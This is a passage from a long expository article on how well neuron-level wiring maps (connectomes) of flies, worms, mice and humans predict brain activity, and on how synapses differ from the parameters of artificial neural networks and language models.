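The model also made accurate predictions about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, which helps trigger antennal cleaning. One group makes 103 synapses onto it and the other 78, so from the counts alone both should activate it. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, this happened because the other group also excited three inhibitory neurons that suppressed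 aBN1, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the light screen and its many easy negatives, the figure was 84%. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger lowered the overall accuracy only to 85% or 88%, so the results don't depend on finely tuned synaptic strength. They depend more on whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The team assumed that the transmitter glutamate inhibits; when they treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

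As a control, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths while keeping their overall distribution. A connectome shuffled or rewired for this purpose is called a null wiring. When the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes a second, MN9 responded in every run with the true wiring but in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs. This difference slightly exaggerates how much the wiring matters, because the team had chosen the strength per synapse to produce a strong MN9 response at exactly that rate. The confirmed predictions about other neurons and other tastes are better evidence that the wiring matters.

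Some of the errors had an identifiable cause. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which in turn inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. The team suspects that Phantom works by reducing the second neuron's inhibition. In the model every neuron is silent until stimulated, so the second neuron was providing no inhibition for Phantom to reduce.

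### Training in place of measurement

Shiu and colleagues gave all neurons the same physiological properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let these properties differ between cell types and found their values by training. Their model, flyvis, covers the motion-detecting pathways behind the fly's right eye. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types. The local wiring, assembled from partial maps, repeats across 721 columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. Many of the real neurons do not spike, so the model neurons don't either. Each passes on its voltage when it is positive and nothing when it is negative, like the most common kind of artificial unit.

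With the wiring known, the team still had to find 734 numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type (130 numbers, counting one very large type as two) and the strength of a single synapse for each of 604 pairs of connected types. Without a connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

They found the 734 numbers by gradient descent. They fed video into the model's light-sensing cells and trained the model to output the direction and speed of movement in each part of the image. A small additional network converted the model's activity into this output. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The team trained 50 models this way, without using any recordings of neurons.

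Training on a task can replace missing measurements because the real circuit performs the task, so values that make the task impossible must be wrong. For example, a neuron might receive brief excitation from facet B and brief inhibition from its neighbour, facet A, with a moving edge taking 50 milliseconds to pass between them. If both signals travel equally fast, they arrive 50 milliseconds apart whichever way the edge moves, so the inhibition doesn't cancel the excitation and the neuron responds to both directions. If the inhibition takes 50 milliseconds longer, the signals arrive together and cancel when the edge moves from A to B, but the neuron still responds when it moves from B to A. A model with this wiring can learn to tell the directions apart only by making the inhibition slower, even if nobody has measured the delay.

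Training produced something similar in flyvis. In real flies, cells called T4 detect moving bright edges. In the best-performing models, they did so through fast excitation and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position, as recordings from flies had shown. The team compared the models with 26 earlier studies of living flies. For 32 cell types (counting two parts of one very large cell separately), experimenters already knew whether the cell prefers light or dark. The median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 and its dark-edge counterpart, T5, are direction-selective, though the 50 models did not all detect motion in the same way.

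Lappalainen and colleagues then tested what the wiring and the training each contributed. Models with the full wiring and random values for the other properties predicted light and dark preferences well, but were poor at predicting which cells respond to which direction. Models trained on the task with only the connections between cell types, and no detail about individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. The wiring and the training therefore each supplied information that the other did not.

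They also used artificial networks to test when the method should work. They built networks that recognise handwritten digits, pretended to know only which units connect, and trained new networks with the same connections to do the same job. When each unit connected to 10% of its possible partners, the activity of matching units in the old and new networks had a correlation of 0.85. At 80% it fell to 0.38, because more connections leave more ways to solve the task. When the new networks were also given rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. These results are encouraging for the method, because nervous systems are sparsely connected and synapse counts give some idea of connection strength.

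The method requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. They have studied the fly's motion pathway for decades, but most brain circuits have no such obvious task to train a model on. Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University told The Transmitter that simulations like this can provide a "sketch" of what a brain area does but become unreliable for individual cells. Benjamin Cowley said that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match behaviour.

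### A simulated fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. According to the announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result of the light screen, whereas Shiu and colleagues reported 91% across all their tests.

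Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more restrained. The brain was the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and the body was NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals from the body to the brain and back. Virtual sugar or dust activated the matching sensory neurons, and activity spread through the connectome to a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. One pair of these neurons controlled steering, one type set the walking speed and another started grooming.

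Separate programs, rather than the connectome, controlled the legs. These programs were trained to imitate real flies and turned the commands into steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affected the movement. The flyvis model was connected to the eyes, but Eon called its signals "decorative" because they had little effect on what the fly did. The brain model could activate escape neurons when an object loomed, but the body had no escape behaviour.

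In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who helped build flyvis, said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem by giving a simulated fly the nervous system of a worm. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington sent signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and the group argues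 that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

Realistic walking is therefore not evidence that a connectome is producing the behaviour. This criticism applies more to the walking of Eon's fly than to its responses to sugar and dust, which depend on identified cells that have the same function in real flies. Eon's model attempts to emulate a few paths from the senses to descending neurons, but it simulates walking rather than emulating it. To show how much the connectome contributes to the other behaviours, Eon would have to replace it with a null wiring and see which of them remain.

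### An untrained brain and nerve cord

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran that kind of control in a different model, described in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of one female fly. They kept all of Shiu's parameters, including the 0.275 mV per synapse, and trained nothing. For the null wiring, they gave every neuron new partners at random but kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections and whether it excites or inhibits.

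They first tested 15 pathways with known roles, without a body and against criteria written down in advance. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose most of that effect in the rewired network, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. Seven passed, four failed, and the other four passed only in part or under altered conditions. A pathway could generally drive its target if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses.

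The failures and partial passes helped show where the model falls short. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's emergency take-off, could not activate the motor neuron for jumping until the team added an electrical connection that exists in real flies but not in the map. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity in the legs on one side, but a silent network has no activity to reduce, which was also the problem with Phantom. Sugar drove MN9 only under the strongest stimulation, and then at just 1.9 spikes a second. A likely reason is that the synapse strength was chosen for the map Shiu's team used and is too low for the new map, which lists fewer synapses per neuron.

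The group then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources, some behind walls. They repeated this with 20 simulated flies. On average, flies with the true wiring reached 95% of the sources and rewired flies reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%. When the group replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting angle, with its senses disconnected, the fly reached 2% of the sources. Navigation therefore depended on continuous sensory feedback.

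The gap between 95% and 18% is harder to interpret than it looks because the network supplied only one number to the fly's steering. A hand-written rule set the direction of each turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network's number, the valence, set whether the fly turned towards the odour or away from it, and how sharply. It came from the output neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, and rewiring reduced it from 1.41 to 0.11. In a simpler arena with three sources, the group fixed the valence near its normal value by hand, and the average number of sources that rewired flies reached rose from 0.1 to 2.55.

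This number also hardly varied with the real wiring. The output neurons fired about 154 spikes per 50-millisecond step in every run. About two-thirds of the mushroom body's main cells fired whether or not there was an odour, while in a real fly only 5 to 10% respond to an odour. The real wiring thus carried a strong, steady signal to approach, which random wiring did not, but this falls well short of computing a route. Minnick and colleagues say they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

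A test of learning had the same weakness. The group let synapses in the mushroom body weaken whenever a punishment signal arrived together with activity. After training, none of 20 flies approached an odour that all of them had approached before. But flies that received the punishment without the odour also avoided it, because their cells were active even when no odour was present. The group then reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, which made the cells respond mainly to odours. After this change, only flies that had experienced the odour and the punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

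### Mouse and human simulations

The largest models contain far more neurons but much less information about how they connect. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. The simulated neurons are more detailed than integrate-and-fire neurons, because the program calculates voltage separately in many parts of each cell's branches.

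The team took the properties of these cells from the institute's database of cell types, and the wiring from its atlas of connections between brain regions. Such an atlas can show that one region sends fibres to another, but not which cell contacts which. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the result "a technical milestone" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The simulation shows that a computer can run a model of this size and detail, but not whether the model's activity resembles that of any mouse.

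Researchers at Fudan University have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often the neurons fired.

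The wiring came from MRI scans of one of the researchers. The scans divided the brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each, and gave a rough estimate of how strongly each pair of blocks is connected. Fewer than 1% of the pairs had any connection, which left about four million estimates. The program used these to generate the long-range part of its 47.8 trillion synapses at random. The scans do not show which way signals travel along a fibre, and the researchers assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory.

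Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI recordings. With the person at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but the team had adjusted the model's synapse strengths to match those same signals. In a harder test, the person looked at pictures and rated them. The team fitted only the input to the brain's first visual area and let the activity spread from there. The correlation averaged 0.53 across the brain.

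The same study gives a good reason not to judge a model by its number of neurons. The team fitted a smaller model with 200 million neurons, then used the results to generate the full-sized one, which had 430 times as many. They report that the two models produced highly consistent blood-flow signals, so the extra neurons added little that this test could detect.

Models also differ in the number of synapses per neuron. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a model with 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses, or about 12,000 synapses per neuron. The Fudan model has almost 25,000 times as many neurons but an average of only about 560 synapses per neuron, which is less realistic.

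Schons attributes the difficulty of building a faithful model more to a lack of data for setting each neuron's parameters than to a lack of computing power. He notes that a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. That is more than six times as many neurons as the worm has, yet nobody has built a good model of the worm.

A model of identified cells can also be tested in ways that a larger, statistical model cannot. Shiu and colleagues silenced a cell type called Roundup in their model, predicted that a fly without it would respond less to water, and confirmed this in real flies. Nobody could make the same comparison with the Fudan model, even with a perfect recording of the researcher's brain, because none of the model's neurons corresponds to a particular neuron in that brain.

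## How a synapse differs from a parameter

In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, a single number represents one neuron's effect on another, so each connection works like a parameter in an artificial network. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) makes a similar assumption about wiring maps in general. It argues that maps of single synapses suit network models better than coarser maps, partly because the synapses have "known polarity, weight, and sometimes neurotransmitter identity".

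A parameter is a number that an artificial neural network uses in its computation, whereas a microscope image of a synapse gives only indirect evidence of such a number.

| Property | Parameter | Synapse | What an electron microscope shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Part of the number | Depends on the transmitter and the receptor | Clues to the transmitter |
| Strength | The number itself | Depends on the amount of transmitter, the receptors and the position on the dendrite | Size, number and position of contacts |
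| Timing | None of its own | Has a delay and fades over milliseconds or longer | Rough clues, such as the length of the axon |
| Change with use | Usually none after training | Frequent | A single moment |
| Dependence on chemical state | None | Can become stronger, weaker or silent | Almost nothing |
| Exact value | Anyone with the file can copy it | Researchers can only estimate it, from recordings | No value |

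The sign of a synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, depends on the receiving cell as well as the sending one. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the worm. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which excites many cells, but its target OLL has a receptor that responds to acetylcholine by letting in chloride, which inhibits the cell. Some neurons also release two transmitters with opposite effects, including cells in the mammalian retina that release both acetylcholine and the inhibitory transmitter GABA. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues, 2026) was the first analysis of the worm's recurring wiring patterns to include signs. It came 40 years after the wiring map and had to take the signs from other data.

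Modellers usually estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, but they disagree about how to use the count. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) describe two options, the absolute number of synapses and the share of the receiving cell's total. Suppose a neuron makes 50 synapses onto a small cell that has 100 inputs and 50 onto a large cell that has 1,000. The two connections are equally strong by absolute number, but the first is ten times as strong by share. A synapse can also be visible but send no signal. Mice appear to have many of these silent synapses, according to The Transmitter.

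A parameter has no timing of its own, because the program fixes the order of the calculations. In a brain, a delay can determine what a circuit computes, as it does in the fly's motion detectors. A wiring map doesn't show how long the delay is.

Synapses also change while the brain is using them. For example, experience alters the strength of connections in the fly's compass circuit, which tracks the direction the animal is facing. A wiring map doesn't show the learning rule, which describes how activity changes those strengths. An artificial network's parameter file doesn't contain its learning rule either, but the network's developers wrote that rule and still have the code. Unlike synapses, the parameters of most language models stay the same after release, and a conversation changes only the model's activations.

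The effect of chemical state is clearest in a small group of neurons that controls the crab's stomach. Neuromodulators there strengthen some connections and weaken others, so the same wiring can work as several circuits. Randi and colleagues compare the wiring to a menu from which the animal selects. Even in a fixed chemical state, an experimenter can't measure a synapse's strength exactly, partly because it releases transmitter somewhat at random.

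### Signals that bypass chemical synapses

Gap junctions are electrical and follow a different rule from chemical synapses. The current through one is

I = G × (V₁ − V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages of the two cells and G measures how easily current passes between them. If the first cell is at −40 mV and the second at −60 mV, current flows from the first to the second. If the voltages swap, it flows back through the same junction. A weight in an artificial network passes a signal in one direction only, and the size of that signal doesn't depend on the state of the receiving unit.

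For this reason, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) analyses the worm's gap junctions as a network without directions, separately from its chemical synapses. The difference may matter for behaviour. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. The simulated activity closely resembled recordings, and the modellers propose that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles in the switching. Electron microscopy often misses gap junctions, including the one that Minnick and colleagues had to add to their fly model.

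Neuromodulators can drift to any cell with a matching receptor, whether or not a synapse connects it to the neuron that released them. They include monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Neurons pack many of these molecules into containers called dense-core vesicles and can release them away from any synapse. If no synapse joins the two cells, a wiring map shows no connection between them.

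### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how much such signals matter by stimulating single neurons in the worm's head and recording the rest. They engineered the worms for optogenetic stimulation and calcium imaging, and used coloured markers to identify each neuron. They held each worm still, aimed a spot of light about the size of a neuron at one cell for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and recorded the others for half a minute before stimulating the next.

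The team tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, using 113 worms in sessions of up to 40 minutes. In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, stimulating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The team calls these pairs functionally connected. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory. Both percentages are probably too low, because weak or rarely measured responses fail the test, and inhibition can be detected only in a neuron that is already active.

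Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. But the test detected no functional connection in a large fraction of directly wired pairs.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the team could not just compare responses with synapse counts. They built a connectome-constrained model of the worm, using connection strengths from the wiring map, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each model neuron and compared the results with the recordings. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one. Overall, though, the model's R² was negative, meaning its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

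The assumed strengths and signs might have been wrong, so the team next fitted them to the recordings, allowing only connections that were in the map. Agreement improved but was still poor.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein called UNC-31, which neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. If some signals travel outside synapses, these worms should have fewer functional connections, and the wiring map should predict their activity better. Both were true, although the map still predicted activity poorly.

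The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. The model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm maps.

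The team searched for other pairs of neurons with a functional connection in normal worms and good evidence that the mutants lacked it. They found 53, most of which had a matching neuropeptide and receptor. The signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some took less than a second. Here the neuropeptides worked much like ordinary transmitters, although neuroscientists had mostly studied them as slow influences on how excitable a neuron is.

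The experiment has limits. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may have differed too. Randi and colleagues also note that drifting molecules may work unusually well in an animal as small as a worm. A model's poor predictions can come from the modeller's assumptions as well as from the map.

Later work from the same laboratory suggests that the assumptions were a large part of the problem. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model by Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues that allows connections only where the worm has synapses and learns their strengths from part of the recordings. The team then tested the model on recordings from other worms. Responses vary from worm to worm, so no model could predict them perfectly, but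 this model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as different worms' responses matched each other. Models with a shuffled connectome did much worse, and adding connections that were not in the map did not improve the predictions.

This is strong evidence that the wiring shows where signals can travel, but it doesn't show that their strength can be read from the map, because the strengths came from recordings. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that wireless signals could still be very important for any individual connection. The fitted model might also represent a neuropeptide signal as a chain of wired steps that happens to end at the right cell.

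### The worm's wireless network

*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps the worm's likely monoamine signals and some of its neuropeptide signals from gene-expression data. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) gives a much fuller map of the neuropeptide signals. For this second map, the researchers screened more than 55,000 combinations of neuropeptide and receptor in the laboratory and kept 92 pairings in which a low concentration of the neuropeptide activated the receptor. They drew a connection wherever one neuron makes the neuropeptide, another has the receptor, and the two neurons are close enough together.

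To decide how far to assume a neuropeptide could travel, they looked for receptors that would be useless if it acted only nearby. For instance, only the ASG neurons make the neuropeptide CAPA-1, and their axons run through one of the four layers of the worm's main nerve bundle. CAPA-1's receptor occurs in all four layers, so the neuropeptide presumably crosses between them.

The stricter of two versions of the neuropeptide map counts a connection only if both neurons have fibres in the same bundle. It contains 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. With 302 neurons there are 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible connections, so the neuropeptide map has about 31,000 and the synaptic map about 2,300. The two maps share 1,522 pairs, which is 5% of the neuropeptide connections and about two-thirds of the synaptic ones. Most wired pairs therefore have a second possible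 channel that the wiring map doesn't show. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses but have many neuropeptide connections in both directions.

These are possible signals rather than measured ones. A neuron may make a neuropeptide but rarely release it, and a receptor that works in a dish may have little effect in the animal. The number of connections that matter at any given moment probably lies between the 53 strong candidates from Randi's experiment and the 31,000 possible connections. This chemical network can also change while the cells stay the same. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* reports that related worm species have matching neurons but differ considerably in which neurons make particular neuropeptides and receptors.

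### Comparing the wiring with the flow of signals

Even if a wiring map can't predict single responses, it might still show how a brain is broadly organised, such as which neurons work as a group. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) tested this with Randi's measurements in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*. They sorted the same 188 head neurons into communities twice, once by their wiring and once by their functional connections.

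Grouping the worm's neurons by wiring gave 20 communities, while grouping them by signals gave six. The two groupings scored 0.105 for agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more agreement than chance. One community that matched well was the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

The best-connected neurons, or hubs, also differed. The signalling network had 16 hubs, and only two of them, AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward crawling, were also hubs in the wiring. A neuron's number of wired connections had a correlation of only 0.22 with its number of functional connections. The wiring runs mainly from sensory neurons through intermediate neurons to motor neurons, but the functional connections showed no clear direction like this.

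Some of this mismatch may come from the measurements. The neurons with the most functional connections also tended to be the ones the team had observed most often, though Dvali and colleagues found that this could not fully explain the hubs.

A more basic difficulty is that the wiring map lists only direct connections, while a functional connection can pass through many cells. The same comparison could give a mismatch even in an artificial network, where all signals travel through the weighted connections. A unit in the first layer may strongly affect a unit in the tenth without any weight linking the two directly. The result is therefore a good reason not to assume that a hub in a wiring diagram is an influential neuron, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from signals outside the wiring.

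### Predicting the responses of fly neurons

Currier and Clandinin's recordings from 43 types of visual neuron in the fly test more directly whether synapses can be equated with weights. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), an earlier conference report on the project, adds direction of movement and colour to the properties that the connectome predicts well. However, the spread of a cell's branches is a poor guide to the size of the area to which it responds, with a correlation of only 0.19 according to Yongqi Li's summary of Currier and Clandinin.

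According to the conference report, a weighted sum of a cell's inputs, with weights taken from the connectome, described its responses poorly. Currier and Clandinin found that a few strong inputs have a disproportionate influence, and that a cell's strong inputs respond more alike than chance would produce. Li's summary defines a strong input as one that supplies at least 5% of a cell's synapses, as about a tenth of connections do. A model that gave these inputs most of the influence did better than the weighted sum for 28 of the 43 types.

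Cells that responded alike tended to have similar wiring, but cells with similar wiring did not reliably respond alike. A small difference in wiring can therefore go with a large difference in function. Some of the error may come from the slow signals of calcium imaging. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Methods*, maintains that fly maps can already be used to predict function from structure, which is right for angle, direction and colour.

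### Computation inside a single neuron

A large neuron in the cortex does more than an artificial unit, because its synapses affect one another before their signals reach the cell body.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the difference by training artificial networks to imitate simulated neurons. Each network received the same incoming spikes as the simulated neuron and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in Shiu's fly model, almost perfectly.

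The team then tried to reproduce a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites. The simplest kind of layered network failed, however wide or deep they made it. A network that scans its input over time succeeded, using seven layers of 128 units each. The 2021 version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* reports that five to eight layers are required.

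Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, NMDA. It passes much more current when the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of a synapse depends on whether its neighbours on the same branch are active. Suppose two synapses each raise the voltage by 1 mV when active alone, but raise it by a total of 5 mV when active together. A sum with fixed weights can't reproduce this, because weights that fit the separate effects predict a total of 2 mV. With the NMDA receptors removed from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

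The team imitated a simulation, so the result depends on how well that simulation matches a living cell. The size of the imitating network also depends heavily on its design. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network had 9.2 million parameters and that four layers would have done nearly as well. A network of the same type built for that later study had 31 million, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with built-in features of a real neuron, such as slowly fading memory, that matched the same kind of cell with a few thousand parameters.

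Researchers can still use such networks to compare neurons if they keep the design the same. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), who released their networks as *FCI neuron TCNs*, trained the same three-layer design on 24 simulated neurons and scored each neuron by how badly the network predicted its spikes. By this measure, human pyramidal cells are more complex than those of rats. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), an earlier account of the work, attributes the difference mainly to the human cells' NMDA receptors and to the larger surface and different branching of their dendrites.

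### Shared weights and attention

Unlike a synapse, a single parameter can also set the strength of many connections. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same set of weights at every position in the picture. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels has nine weights, and applying it at a million positions makes nine million connections. *Deep Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Chips for Big Data Analysis* describes such shared weights as "constrained to be identical". If training improves the filter's response to an edge in one corner, the improvement applies everywhere in the picture.

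A synapse works in only one place, and a brain has to build or learn each copy of a circuit separately. Wernet and Silies (2026) report in *Imprecision in Vision* that even in the repeating columns of the fly's eye, cells of a single type differ in the number and identity of their partners and in their relative numbers of synapses. They argue that such variation is the rule in the fly's visual system. The flyvis model instead used the same synaptic strengths in every column.

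Language models reuse their weights for every word of a text. They also rely on attention, an operation that decides afresh for each input how much each word affects another. The model uses fixed parameters to turn the activations for each word into lists of numbers, including a query (q) and a key (k). The attention that the current word pays to word i is

aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

leaving out a scaling factor. The sum in the denominator runs over all the words available, so the values of a add up to 1.

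A simplified example uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and only two of its earlier words. "Trophy" has the key (1, 0), "suitcase" has the key (0, 1), and the query at "big" is (2, 0). The dot products q·k are 2 and 0, so "trophy" gets e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 of the attention and "suitcase" gets 0.12. If the last word is "small" instead and its query is (0, 2), the shares swap and information flows mainly from "suitcase", although no parameter has changed.

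Attention values are closer than parameters to the strengths of active connections, and the parameter file doesn't list them. In the brain, neuromodulators also change which connections are effective, but they act on many synapses at once, and nobody can yet record their effect on every synapse. By contrast, anyone with a language model's parameters can run a sentence through the model and save every attention value exactly.

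### Comparing synapse counts with parameter counts

Counting each synapse as one parameter would make a language model with one trillion parameters about a hundredth the size of the human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The synapse count is itself uncertain. *The Few, the Strong* (2005) says that each neuron has hundreds or even thousands of connections. With 86 billion neurons, an average of 500 connections per neuron would give 43 trillion synapses, and an average of 5,000 would give 430 trillion.

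It is also unclear what to count when comparing the size of a brain with that of an artificial network. An artificial network normally has one weight for each connected pair of units, but two neurons often share several synapses. The worm has about 7,000 synapses but only about 2,300 connected pairs, so the choice changes its relative size threefold. In artificial networks that share weights, by contrast, one parameter serves many connections, so there are far fewer parameters than connections.

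Some people try to correct for the complexity of neurons. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, an online post about Beniaguev's result, suggested that comparisons which ignore this complexity probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains. That may be true, but the result doesn't provide an exchange rate. Multiplying different estimates by 86 billion neurons gives very different totals:

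| Assumption | Parameters for a human brain |
|---|---|
| One per synapse | 100 trillion |
| 3,000 per neuron, as in the Expressive Leaky Memory model | about 260 trillion |
| 9.2 million per neuron, as in the seven-layer network | about 790,000 trillion |

The last two totals differ by a factor of about 3,000, although both come from imitating the same kind of cell. Both are also calculated as if every neuron were a large pyramidal cell, but most neurons in the human brain are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs. The computation needed for one machine to imitate another also depends on how different the two machines are, as well as on how powerful they are. For example, a person needs minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, which a pocket calculator does at once, but this doesn't mean the calculator has more computing power than a brain.

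A count also can't show what a network has learned. A language model has the same number of parameters before and after training, but before training their values are random and the model produces gibberish.

Counts are more useful for practical questions about one kind of system. An engineer can calculate that a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, needs two terabytes of memory to hold them. A mapping team can use the number of synapses in a brain to estimate how many contacts its software must find. To convert a synapse count into terabytes of memory, researchers would need to know how many distinguishable strengths a synapse can have and how much of what a brain stores lies outside its synapses.

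## Why one wiring map fits many mechanisms

A connectome leaves out some physiological quantities, and different values for them can produce the same activity. Models that propose different mechanisms can therefore fit the data equally well. This problem, called underdetermination, limits what a successful model proves about a brain. A related problem affects artificial networks, even though all their parameters are known.

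### An example with two neurons

Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B, and B's firing rate follows

r_B = e × (10 × s × r_A + I)

Here r_A and r_B are the firing rates of A and B in spikes per second, and s is the strength of one synapse. B's excitability, e, is the number of spikes per second B fires for each unit of input. I is any current an experimenter injects into B. The wiring map gives the number 10 but not s or e.

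| Mechanism | s | e | B's rate when A fires at 20 | B's rate when A is silent and I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak synapses onto an excitable cell | 0.1 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Strong synapses onto a sluggish cell | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 5 |

With no injected current, B fires twice as fast as A under both mechanisms, whatever A's firing rate. A physiologist therefore couldn't tell which mechanism is right just by recording the two cells, however long the recording, but could find out quickly by injecting current into B.

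A real neuron has many more unknowns than this, because its excitability depends on several kinds of ion channel. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) points out that spike times, the most widely available recordings, rarely reveal which combination of channel properties produced them. The combination matters in medicine because many drugs act on these channels.

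Prinz, Bucher and Marder measured how common such coincidences are in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They used three model neurons and seven synapses to simulate the pyloric circuit, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order to drive part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. They prepared five or six variants of each neuron, with different ion channels, and five or six strengths for each synapse, then ran every combination. Of just over 20 million networks, about 450,000, or 2%, produced a rhythm that matched recordings from lobsters on all 15 features they checked, such as the length of the cycle and the timing of each burst.

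The rhythm therefore ruled out 98% of the combinations, but the rest varied widely. Some had nearly indistinguishable activity despite very different synapses and ion channels. Prinz and colleagues suggested that healthy animals might differ from one another in the same way.

Such differences can change what a part appears to do. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 acceptable models of the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus that helps keep similar inputs apart. Four of them had similar activity in their main cells and separated inputs about equally well, but their synaptic strengths differed greatly. In one of the four, one cell type, the mossy cells, never fired. A researcher who had built only that model might have concluded that mossy cells are unnecessary.

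### How many neurons need recording

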